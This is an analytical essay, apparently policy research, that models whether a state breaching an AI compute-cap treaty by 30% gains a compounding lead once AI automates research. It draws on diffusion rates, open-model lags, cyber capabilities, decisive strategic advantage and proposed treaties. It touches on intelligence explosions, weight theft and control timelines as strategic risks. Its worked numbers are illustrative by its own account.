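
A_rival(t) = A_leader(t − L)

Similarly, if two cars leave town two minutes apart on the same road and both drive at the speed limit, the second car passes every sign two minutes after the first, even where the limit changes.

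The capability gap is whatever the leader gained in the last L months, so it widens as progress speeds up. If a margin of m bought the lead when efficiency was growing at g₀, then L = ln(m) / g₀, and

gap = m^p

where p is the leader's average pace over the last L months, as a multiple of g₀. With a margin of 1.3, the gap is 1.7 when progress is twice as fast as at the start, and 13.8 when it is ten times as fast.

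The same rule makes a late breach much less valuable than an early one. If a state first exceeds the cap by 30% when methods already improve ten times as fast as today, its rival makes up the difference in about five days.

The result doesn't depend on the exact form of the growth equation. Ord also studies a general version in which the speed of progress can be any function of current capability, and the rival retraces the leader's path in that version too. He lists the widening gap among the dangers of AI that improves AI because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely, even when a rival is only a few months behind.

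### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, not a published forecast. In them, the 30% margin becomes a 1.3x head start in efficiency, and both states have equal compute from then on.

1. Efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at the start, so g₀ = ln(2) / 4.5 = 0.154 a month.
2. The lead is L = ln(1.3) / 0.154 = 1.7 months.
3. Solving the growth equation gives the leader's growth rate after t months as g₀ / (1 − (λ−β) × g₀ × t). For progress to be ten times as fast after 18 months, the bracket must equal 0.1. That requires λ−β = 0.9 / (0.154 × 18) = 0.325.
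4. Since 0.325 × 0.154 = 0.05, the leader's efficiency after t months is (1 − t/20)^(−1/0.325), starting from 1. After 18 months it is 0.1^(−3.08), or about 1,200.
5. The rival is where the leader was after 16.3 months. Its efficiency is 0.185^(−3.08), or about 180.
6. The gap is 1,200 / 180, or about 6.7.

The value of 0.325 is a little below the average of 0.39 that Chan and colleagues used. With 0.39, this version of the calculation would reach a tenfold pace after 15 months instead of 18.

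| Months | Leader's pace compared with today | Leader's efficiency | Rival's efficiency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 17 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 4 | 72 | 29 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 10 | 1,200 | 180 | 6.7 |

At today's pace, efficiency grows about 6.3-fold a year, so a 6.7-fold gap is roughly a year of software progress, even though the rival is still only 1.7 months behind.

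The gap barely moves for the first year, and most of the widening happens in the last three months, so the final figure is very sensitive to the date. The gap is already 21x after 19 months, and the equation reaches infinity after 20. Real software would stop following the equation at some point before month 20, so 6.7x is better read as the gap that fits a tenfold pace than as a forecast for a particular month.

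The result also depends on whether research accelerates. The next table gives the gap after 18 months for three values of λ−β and two margins.

| λ−β | Pace after 18 months compared with today | Gap if m = 1.3 | Gap if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | 10 | 6.7 | 38 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| −0.325 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.5 |

When λ−β is negative, the rival stays 1.7 months behind, but 1.7 months brings less and less progress, so the gap shrinks.

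The lead formula assumes steady growth, but in the accelerating case growth was slightly slower just before the clock started. Allowing for that raises the earlier figures of 6.7 and 38 to 7.1 and 48. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about λ−β.

### How much of the margin carries over?

The example overstates what a state gains by breaking the cap once, because it assumes the whole margin carries over to every later model. A state that went back to complying would have to train its next model with the permitted compute, and would keep only the better methods its oversized model had found.

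That remainder is small. Suppose the two states begin with the same methods, and the cheater's model makes its research 13% more productive, a mid-range estimate for a 30% margin. After three months, the cheater is about 12 days of research ahead of its rival, and it keeps that lead if it then returns to the cap. By the time the cheater's research is ten times as fast as today, its software is 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's, compared with 6.7 times in the example.

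A cheater that keeps exceeding the cap gains more. If research effort rises in proportion to a model's effective compute, the extra training compute multiplies the growth rate by m^λ:

g = m^λ × k × A^(λ−β)

For a margin of 1.3, the factor is 1.14 if λ is 0.5 and 1.3 if λ is 1. For a margin of 1.1, it is between 1.05 and 1.1 over the same range of λ. The 13% estimate is near the low end of the range for a margin of 1.3.

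A 13% speed advantage lengthens the cheater's lead by about four days a month. A 1.7-month lead in methods would take 13 months of continuous cheating to build, so the direct effect of a small margin is modest at first.

A modest head start becomes large if the breach continues until research is very fast. After 16 months, the cheater's software would be about nine times as efficient as the rival's. The cheater would also train with 1.3 times the compute, so its models would have about 12 times the rival's effective compute. If the speed factor were the full 1.3, the gap would be about 42x after 14 months.

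Inspectors therefore have some time to catch a small breach, but they need to catch it before research speeds up much. A 30% overshoot that they stop within a few months leaves the cheater with a lead of days or weeks.

### Gradual automation and growing compute

The example begins with fully automated research, but AI systems are taking over the work gradually. The rival still follows the leader's path, because its models reach each stage of automation at the same level of capability as the leader's did. Gradual automation only makes the gap open less suddenly.

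Forethought's median estimate is that automating research would at first make software progress eight times as fast. If that happened in a single jump, the leader would work at eight times the old pace for 1.7 months while the rival still worked at the old one. The gap would grow from a factor of 1.3 to 1.3⁸, or 8.2. If automation took two years to produce the same speed-up, the gap would reach the same size, but over two years.

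Some of this may have happened already. If AI has made methods improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic, then a 1.3x head start from before the speed-up would now be 1.9x to 2.2x, as long as the follower had sped up in the same way.

Chips and staff are harder to fit into the simple picture because they grow with calendar time. The rival reaches each point on the path later than the leader did, so it has more chips there than the leader had. It therefore moves faster, and the time lead shrinks.

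Gan's model includes this effect. It measures capability on an index from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year at a given level of capability. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and another three to reach 1.

If two states in Gan's equations have equal resources and don't copy each other, and one is 1.7 months ahead, they start about 0.02 apart on the index. When the leader reaches 1, the rival is at 0.83 and needs less than three weeks to get there. The time lead has shrunk by almost two thirds, but the gap on the index has grown to about eight times its starting size.

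### What if progress stops accelerating?

If research in the example stopped accelerating at ten times today's pace because the research loop could not get any shorter, the gap would rise from 6.7 to 13.8 over the next 1.7 months and then stay there.

Because improvements arrive in steps, as Ord points out, a short lead can also come and go. Suppose both states bring in a new generation of models every three months, and the cheater always does so 1.7 months before its rival. The cheater is then a generation ahead for 1.7 months, level for 1.3 months, and then ahead again. A lead of more than three months would keep it ahead all the time.

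An upper limit to software efficiency would eventually close the gap. If software can become at most 1,000 times as efficient as it is today, the leader in the worked example reaches that limit after just under 18 months, when its software is 6.1 times as efficient as its rival's. The rival reaches the limit 1.7 months later, and after that the two differ only in their chips. If progress slowed gradually as software neared the limit, the gap would start to close earlier.

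The leader's advantage would then have lasted a few months at most. Its importance would depend on what the leader did in those months, because a rival that caught up later couldn't undo those actions.

### What if one state has more compute?

Differences in total compute between real states could easily matter more than a 30% breach. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that by the end of 2027 the largest two or three AI companies would each have 15–20% of the world's AI compute. China would have about 12%, increasingly pooled in one national effort. The forecast assumes no treaty. It is a supplement to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of a race to superhuman AI.

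On those figures, the Chinese effort would have 60–80% of a leading company's compute. If λ is 0.5, it would do research at 77–89% of the company's speed. If the Chinese effort gained a 1.7-month head start by breaking a cap, the company would catch up in 8–16 months without cheating or copying anything.

If the better-equipped side cheated instead, its ordinary advantage in chips would, over the same eight to 16 months, add as much to its lead as the breach had. A treaty that limits the size of training runs but leaves large differences in research compute would do little to limit the gain from extra chips. Unequal compute also means that the time lead isn't constant, because the side with more chips gains a little every month.

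### What do the published forecasts imply for a small lead?

Published forecasts of an intelligence explosion mostly describe only the leader, so they provide little direct information about whether a lead would grow. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates one leading project in three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates research taste (the judgement to choose promising directions and experiments), and finally improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

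The model includes growth in compute, but the forecasters also ask what would happen if only research taste improved. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in AI 2027, where each took about 70% as long as the one before.

The forecasters use a formula in which each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so a 20% lengthening corresponds to an r of about 0.79. If λ is 1, a 1.3x head start would then shrink to about 1.2x after 18 months. The median case therefore gives little reason to worry about a 30% margin, but the gap could widen in more than a third of the simulations.

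This comparison understates how fast the forecasters expect progress to be, because growing compute and better automated coding add to the gains from taste. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance that the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The forecasters describe many of their inputs as intuitive guesses.

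Older models are less useful for this question. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model estimates how much effective compute separates AI that can do 20% of tasks from AI that can do all of them, with automation speeding up research along the way. Davidson's original settings gave 2040 as the date for AI that could do all tasks, but compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. With updated inputs, the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

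The distance between partial and full automation still matters for a treaty. If it were, say, 10,000-fold, a 30% lead would cover about 3% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both the cheater and its rival would still have most of the way to go.

AI 2027 describes a different kind of lead, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is well ahead of its competitors when research starts to accelerate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in December 2025 that he still expected roughly the same sequence of events, perhaps a year or two slower, but did not expect any one company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain.

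The AI Futures Project has proposed a starting lead of four to eight months for a race between two states, and Gan uses that figure as an input. In the worked example, such a lead would become a gap of 30x to 140x after 18 months, compared with 6.7x for the 30% margin. A cheater would have to use roughly two to three and a half times the cap to gain that lead from training compute alone. Fears based on a race like the one in AI 2027 therefore don't transfer well to a state that exceeds the cap by 30%.

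### What could a state do with the gap?

A 6.7-fold gap in effective compute corresponds to about ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 5.5 points for each factor of e. That is about two thirds of the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. The cheater's systems would be clearly better than its rival's, but the rival's would be more like last year's model than a different kind of technology. A ten-point gap might matter more at higher levels of capability than it has so far, but nobody can measure that yet.

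The most extreme possibility is a decisive strategic advantage, which requires much more than having the best model. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, under which the leader must have "advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical analogies to argue that such an advantage doesn't require a sudden explosion. He also set out the opposing view, that other projects are always only slightly less powerful than the leader and that coalitions form to counterbalance it. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he acknowledged an important flaw in one of his key arguments and offered an improved version.

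The opposing view fits a small breach of a cap fairly well, because the cheater's lead is short and the compliant states together may have far more compute. But once research is fast, a rival 1.7 months behind could be several times less capable, rather than "only slightly less powerful."

#### Cyber operations, weapons and nuclear deterrence

Chan and colleagues say a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, for example. Software work needs no factories, so a better model could find and exploit software weaknesses within days. They add that defence is also digital and could keep pace with attack, though human procedures may slow defenders down. If a rival takes weeks to install fixes, a seven-week lead could matter a great deal.

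Most other kinds of power take longer to build. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientists must run experiments, manufacturers must set up supply chains for specialised materials, and regulators must approve the results. A cheater with a 1.7-month lead could design a better weapon, but could hardly test it, build it in large numbers and train people to use it before the rival's AI could design the same one.

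Nuclear weapons are probably the largest obstacle to domination. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast discussion of AI and nuclear deterrence, reports the guests' view that a country could never test a first strike or a malware campaign against the real target, which would make it very hard to be nearly certain of success. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, though the networks that connect leaders to their weapons may be vulnerable to cyberattack.

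The guests argue that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes. A rival with 1,000 warheads, for example, would still have 50. A several-fold advantage in effective compute is not obviously enough to reduce that number to zero.

#### Economic advantage

A lead might also compound through the economy. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models two competing economies and finds two possible outcomes. In one, the spread of technology and the cost of adjusting a country's capital reduce early leads. In the other, feedback passes a critical threshold, and even a modest initial lead grows into extreme economic dominance.

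The feedback behind the second outcome depends on more than model quality, so it gives less reason to worry about a small breach than it first appears to. RAND tracks gaps in technology, in how widely each economy uses AI, and in hardware. Better technology encourages wider use, which in turn teaches people how to improve the technology. A cheater that kept its oversized model secret would get little of this feedback.

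Another article titled *Decisive Economic Advantage* adds that a country might gain a decisive advantage from deployment and infrastructure even if its models were no better than its rival's. A slightly better model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a decisive advantage. The RAND research also finds that a follower gets much higher returns from acting while the gap is small than from trying to stop the leader later. This gives treaty parties another reason to respond to a breach early.

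#### How large would a decisive lead have to be?

Gan models an agreed pause between two equally capable states, either of which could cheat in secret, so monitoring has to make cheating unattractive. In this model, how long the pause can last depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to the first six months of full-speed progress is enough, the pause is unsustainable from the start, because inspectors have too little time to find a breach. If the lead has to equal the first 12 months of progress, the pause can last until month 12.4.

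The 1.7-month head start that ended with the rival at 0.83 on Gan's index falls between these two cases, with a final gap equal to roughly the first nine months of progress. A small breach could therefore be decisive under one of Gan's assumptions and harmless under the other. Both thresholds are illustrative, as are the values Gan assigns to winning and losing, so the comparison shows only that the outcome depends on the threshold.

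A state's belief about the threshold could matter as much as the threshold. Chan and colleagues warn that states could take or threaten pre-emptive action if they expect a rival to gain a decisive lead. A government that discovers a 30% breach can't know whether the cheater's lead will stay at 1.3x or widen to 6.7x. If it expects the larger lead, it has a reason to act before research accelerates, even though the breach may never produce a usable advantage.

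## Would rivals who obey the cap stay within months?

Rivals who obey the cap would probably stay within a few months of a state that exceeds it by 30%. If methods keep spreading as they do now, rivals would also close most of the gap within a year of a one-off breach. The cheater could keep and widen its lead if it hid its methods until research was several times faster than today.

The nearly sevenfold gap in the worked example was calculated for two developers that never learn from each other. Real developers constantly do, and most of the case against worrying about a small lead depends on this.

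### Why the lead might not grow

A 30% margin gives the cheater a lead of three weeks to three months. After that, the rival's next model, trained within the cap but with better methods, matches the cheater's oversized one. The rival also has automated researchers, and on a middle estimate the cheater's are only about 13% more productive. Some of what the cheater finds will leak. If inspectors discover the breach, the rival can leave the treaty and train models just as large.

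Developers with much less compute than the leader already stay close behind it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about one eleventh as much. The two models scored 150.0 and 148.2 on the ECI, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 compute figure speculative, but even if it is three times too high, Moonshot used only about a quarter of OpenAI's training compute, whereas a rival at the cap has 77% of the cheater's.

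A follower's models can also be cheap to run, which lets it use more automated researchers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute compared the cost of cyber tasks that two models both solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, but those prices may not reflect how much compute each model needs.

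### How far behind are followers today?

The best-measured lag is between closed models, which users can access only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The leading closed models are American, and most of the leading open ones are Chinese.

Epoch AI found that from January 2023 to October 2025, the best open models trailed the best closed models by three months on average, or about seven ECI points. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson updated the figure for Epoch AI and found an average lag of four months, or eight points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

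This test is lenient toward the follower, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in only 5% of resamples. The lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher. At the recent rate of about 15 ECI points a year, an eight-point gap also equals a little over six months of progress, so six months is probably the better estimate of how long a follower takes to really draw level.

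More recent figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and counted the days since a public closed model first reached each open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Other flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind at release. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind, so being based in the country with the most chips does not guarantee a developer a shorter lag.

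The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, a longer lag.

Cyber skills are a better guide than average scores to what a state could do with a lead. In July 2026, AISI reported on two leading Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One test used 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or reverse-engineering a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

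The other test had the models attack simulated company networks without help. On one network, where the attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at cyber tasks even when new. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Its overall estimate of the lag is four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

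The gap may not have kept narrowing. AISI's comparison does not cover whether open models will reproduce the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

A cheater a month or two ahead would still face rivals with capable cyber weapons of their own. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the vulnerabilities from fixes that had not yet reached users.

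### Would the same lags hold under a treaty?

The lags were measured while developers were publishing research, selling access to their best models and buying more chips every year. A treaty might change all three of these conditions, and a cheater would deliberately change some of them.

The lags are also measured between public releases, whereas a cheater might never release its best model. Edwards and Emberson say their estimate may be too low because leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new research systems internally first, so a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

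Public benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Edwards and Emberson cite evidence that open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often get open models from third-party hosts that may run them badly.

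Part of the catching up depends on access to the leader's model. Some Chinese companies are widely suspected of distilling American models, though most of them deny it. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models' lag behind American ones, then three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. American companies had made their models harder to distil, and the US government had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. These changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each would contribute to any extra lag.

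Rivals may also catch up faster in some skills than in others. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, it was far behind the leading American models, although it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. If so, a rival could seem three months behind on average but be much further behind in the abilities that matter most for research or war.

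The measured lags overstate how far followers would trail under a treaty, because followers have had less compute than leaders. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Under a treaty, a compliant state might have at least as many chips as the cheater.

### When does compounding beat copying?

To add diffusion to the two-developer model, suppose that the rival copies part of the leader's advantage every month as well as doing its own research. Measure the gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's algorithmic efficiency divided by the rival's, so that a 1.3-fold gap is 0.26. While the gap is small,

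growth of the gap = [(λ − β) × g − δ] × gap

The first term is compounding. The leader's better software speeds up its research, by about 9% for a 1.3-fold gap if λ−β is 0.325, as in the worked example. That 9% adds more to the gap when software is already improving faster (a higher g). The second term is copying. The diffusion rate, δ, is the fraction of the gap that copying would remove each year if it continued at its starting pace. The gap widens if compounding is larger than copying and shrinks if it is smaller.

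The measured lags give a rough upper limit for δ. If a follower does no research and only copies, it stops losing ground when it copies as fast as the leader advances, so δ × gap = g. A follower that is L years behind has a gap of g × L, so δ = 1/L. A lag of four months, or a third of a year, gives a δ of 3 a year. At that rate, copying alone would halve the gap every 2.8 months if the leader stopped advancing.

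A follower that does some of its own research needs to copy less to stay four months behind. If Chinese developers have about a seventh of the compute that American ones have, and λ is 0.5, their own research runs at about 37% of the American pace. Copying has to supply the other 63%, which makes δ about 1.9. Two equal developers could stay four months apart without any copying, because the follower would retrace the leader's path. But if smaller training runs cause part of the lag, methods spread faster than the lag suggests, and δ could be higher than 3.

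In the worked example, g is about 1.85 a year at today's pace. If AI systems already did all the research, compounding would be (λ−β) × g, which is 0.325 × 1.85, or about 0.6. It is weaker while humans still do much of the research. With a δ of 3, copying is five times as strong as compounding at 0.6, so compounding would be stronger only if software improved more than five times as fast as it does today.

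This threshold is a rough calculation, not a figure from a published study. The table shows how it changes with the inputs. The left column assumes returns to research effort only slightly above 1. The middle column uses the values from the worked example. The right column combines the higher λ−β of 0.39 from Chan and colleagues' data with methods that improve 10x a year.

| Lag that copying alone would produce | δ per year | Threshold if compounding today is 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
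|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 13x | 6.7x | 4.4x |
| 4 months | 3 | 10x | 5x | 3.3x |
| 6 months | 2 | 6.7x | 3.3x | 2.2x |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 5x | 2.5x | 1.7x |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.7x | already passed | already passed |

Anthropic may be approaching the lower thresholds. Cotra estimates that its methods already improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before AI contributed much, and if so, it has reached both 2.2x and 2.5x. The evidence for a speed-up across the industry is weaker. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, noted in a 2026 report that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. But by November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), above the earlier trend.

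The threshold assumes that δ stays the same while research speeds up, which is doubtful. Some steps in copying take a fixed amount of calendar time, such as waiting for a model to be released or an employee to change jobs. But automated researchers should be good at working out how a rival's product works and at testing rumoured methods. If copying sped up as much as research did, compounding would never overtake it. On this count, the five-fold threshold is probably too low.

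The lead also compounds only if progress keeps accelerating. If research settled at ten times today's pace, the leader's better software would no longer let it do research faster than the rival, and the rival would close the gap again by copying.

### What copying does to the worked example

Diffusion shrinks the final gap in the worked example a great deal.

| δ per year | Gap after 18 months |
|---|---|
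| 0 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.03 |

With a δ of 3, the lead is almost gone by month 16, when the pace passes the five-fold threshold, so compounding has very little lead left to increase.

A continuing breach is more serious because the cheater keeps adding to its lead. Without copying, 16 months of continuous cheating makes its software about nine times as efficient as the rival's. Copying with a δ of 3 still prevents the most extreme outcomes and holds the software advantage to about 2x. However, the extra training compute raises the gap in effective compute to about 2.6x, twice what the margin alone would give.

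### Secrecy and one-way copying

A cheater would try to keep its findings secret. It could stop publishing, refuse to sell access to its model, and restrict what its staff may say or where they may work. IFP recommends that the US government help companies prevent distillation and protect model weights (the parameters of a trained model) from theft, partly to lengthen the American lead over China. If such measures work, they lower δ, and they would protect a cheater's secrets just as well as anyone else's.

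Theft is the hardest channel to close, and it can erase a lead at once. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warns that a country that stole the weights of an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion without training anything. If it were less cautious than the leader, it could reach superintelligence first. He had China in mind, but a state that obeys the cap could also steal weights from one that cheats.

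Copying may also run in only one direction, since a secret project can read everything its rivals publish and share nothing itself. Suppose two developers have equal chips and equally good researchers, but one publishes all its findings and the other publishes none. If 30% of the open developer's findings are new to the secretive one and add fully to its own, the secretive one improves 30% faster. With these invented numbers, the advantage from secrecy is more than twice the 13% research advantage from the extra training compute.

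The real benefit is probably smaller. Different teams tend to find overlapping methods, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments showed, and leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret. A state could also benefit from this asymmetry without breaking the compute cap if it stopped publishing, unless the treaty had rules about publication.

A small secret project makes most of its progress by copying the legal sector's findings without sharing its own. If its own research runs at 10% of the legal sector's pace and it can use everything the legal sector finds, it keeps up. Its own findings could also put its software about 1.2 times ahead after a year, if none of them duplicated public ones. If the legal sector publishes only half of its findings, the project's total pace is about 60% of the legal sector's, and it falls behind.

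### Could the cap keep rivals from automating research?

The counterargument assumes that rivals will have automated researchers almost as good as the cheater's. A strict treaty might prevent that, since stopping fully automated research could be one of its purposes. The cheater might then cross the threshold for automating research while its rivals stayed below it as long as they obeyed.

Under a fixed cap, better methods would take rivals over the threshold too, a few months later. Rivals would stay below it only if the treaty also restricted research or lowered the cap as methods improved. With a falling cap, copying the cheater's methods wouldn't help them, because governments that wanted to hold capabilities down would have to lower the cap again if leaked methods made smaller models more capable.

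This is the most worrying case for a small margin, but it requires the threshold to lie in a narrow range. If experts agreed only that the threshold was somewhere within a 100-fold range of effective compute above the cap, they might treat every level as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the threshold was no more than 30% above the cap would then be about 6%. A treaty that left room for error would set its cap well below the suspected threshold, so a 30% breach would very probably fall short. A cheater could still reach the threshold by staying in breach and improving its methods faster than the treaty allows.

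### How quickly could a rival respond?

A rival has to notice the breach, decide what to do, and then train a model or restart research. Training time is the easiest of these to estimate. If the rival is in the middle of a legal 90-day run, it can match a 30% overshoot by running the same chips for 27 more days. If it has just finished a run, a new one takes about three months, but by then its methods would have improved enough to match the cheater's first model even under the cap.

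Rivals could take much longer to notice a breach and decide how to respond. Inspectors may need months to confirm a suspicion, and a government may hesitate to abandon a treaty because a rival exceeded the cap by 30%. It could respond proportionately, for example by insisting on a cap 30% higher for everyone. That would remove the cheater's advantage without ending the treaty, but a country that expects this response has little to lose by cheating.

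Responding late sets a rival back only a little at today's pace of research, but much more once research is fast. Suppose the cheater does research 13% faster than its rival, neither copies from the other, and the rival takes six months to respond. If research holds steady at today's pace, the cheater's software gains 13% on the rival's in that time. At five times today's pace, it gains a factor of 1.8, and at ten times, a factor of 3.3.

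Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI systems do and how fast their algorithms improve. They propose this mainly to detect an intelligence explosion early. Treaty parties could also use the reports to learn in advance how quickly they would have to react.

A slow response to cheating sets compliant rivals back much further if the treaty restricts research. Suppose legal methods improve 1.5x a year and a cheater's improve 6x a year. Each undetected month adds about three weeks to the cheater's lead. After a year, the cheater's software is four times as efficient as its rivals', and a rival that immediately returned to full speed would be about nine months behind.

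The threat to leave also deters breaches. If every state abandons the cap after a breach, total compute matters again, and a violator with fewer chips than its rivals loses more than it gained from the 30%. The threat does less to deter a state that already has the most compute.

### Is a lead worth having because it buys time for safety?

Aschenbrenner argues that even a lead of a few months would be valuable, because the leader could use it to work on safety. He thinks a developer might need to slow down by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its systems. IFP argues more mildly that a longer American lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated research.

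A small breach of a cap doesn't gain a state much time. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of two years instead of two months could make all the difference, and that a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety". Exceeding the cap by 30% would give a lead of less than two months at recent rates of progress, so a two-month pause would use up the whole lead. If methods improved 6x a year, a state that wanted six months for safety from extra compute alone would have to use two to three times the cap.

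AISI describes the four to seven months before open models catch up as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Defenders can do this because the developers of closed models give them access, so if the cheater hid its model, only the cheater could prepare.

The argument for a safety lead also depends on the leader slowing down once it is ahead. A state that broke a treaty to get ahead has strong reasons to keep going, since its rivals may soon discover the breach. The rivals would also be rushing, and Aschenbrenner himself considers a close race the most dangerous situation.

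A treaty that slows everyone, which he dismisses as fanciful, would gain far more time if it held. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast that slower compute growth would add four years to the wait for AI that can complete month-long tasks. Even if automated research cut that delay to a tenth, it would be nearly five months, and the state that exceeded the cap by 30% would give that up for a lead of less than two months.

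## How far could a secret project get under the treaties proposed so far?

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, a secret project would probably need a decade or more to build AI that outperforms the best human experts, because it would have about a thirtieth of the compute that a leading developer had before the deal. Under a stricter agreement drafted by researchers at MIRI, the project would move even more slowly, but any progress would put it further ahead because the treaty would stop everyone else from advancing. Neither agreement is in force.

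### Two designs for a treaty

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes Plan A year by year. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Legal developers keep adding chips, but only in data centres that both countries can inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the limits in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. They hold it there while huge numbers of these systems work out how to make stronger AI safe.

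Better methods play only a small part in this growth. Developers publish their training code but keep their models' weights secret. Regulators slow research on algorithms, which leaves less for secret projects to copy. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives another reason for relying on chips. Developers with compute to spare can use safer methods that are less efficient. The co-author calls this lost efficiency a safety tax.

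*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from MIRI, proposes a treaty that would stop almost all of this. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e), about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing AI models.

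| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Legal up to a capability ceiling that rises over time | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | Stock keeps growing, in inspected data centres | Monitored sites only, apart from groups of 16 H100e or fewer |
| Research on better methods | Slowed and published | Illegal if it leads towards superintelligence |
| Intended length | About ten years | Possibly decades |

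### How big would a secret project be?

The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese secret project could start with 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a breach. The estimate assumes that the project began a year before the deal and that the United States enforced the deal competently. A co-author puts the median at about 0.5%. An American project would probably be about the same size, though the team has studied that case less closely. It is possible that neither country would attempt one.

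The scenario gives its Chinese project about 500,000 H100e when the world has about 200 million, a share of 0.25%, or half the median. Alexander uses 1.5%, the share of existing chips he says inspectors would fail to locate, which is slightly above the top of the interval. These two descriptions of the same plan therefore differ about sixfold in the size of the secret project.

One of the plan's authors has also said that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. Thirty times 500,000 is 15 million H100e, or 7.5% of the world's total. If about half of a company's chips are used for research, that fits Dean's forecast that each of the largest companies will hold 15–20% of the world's AI compute. The scenario assumes roughly the same split for the world as a whole.

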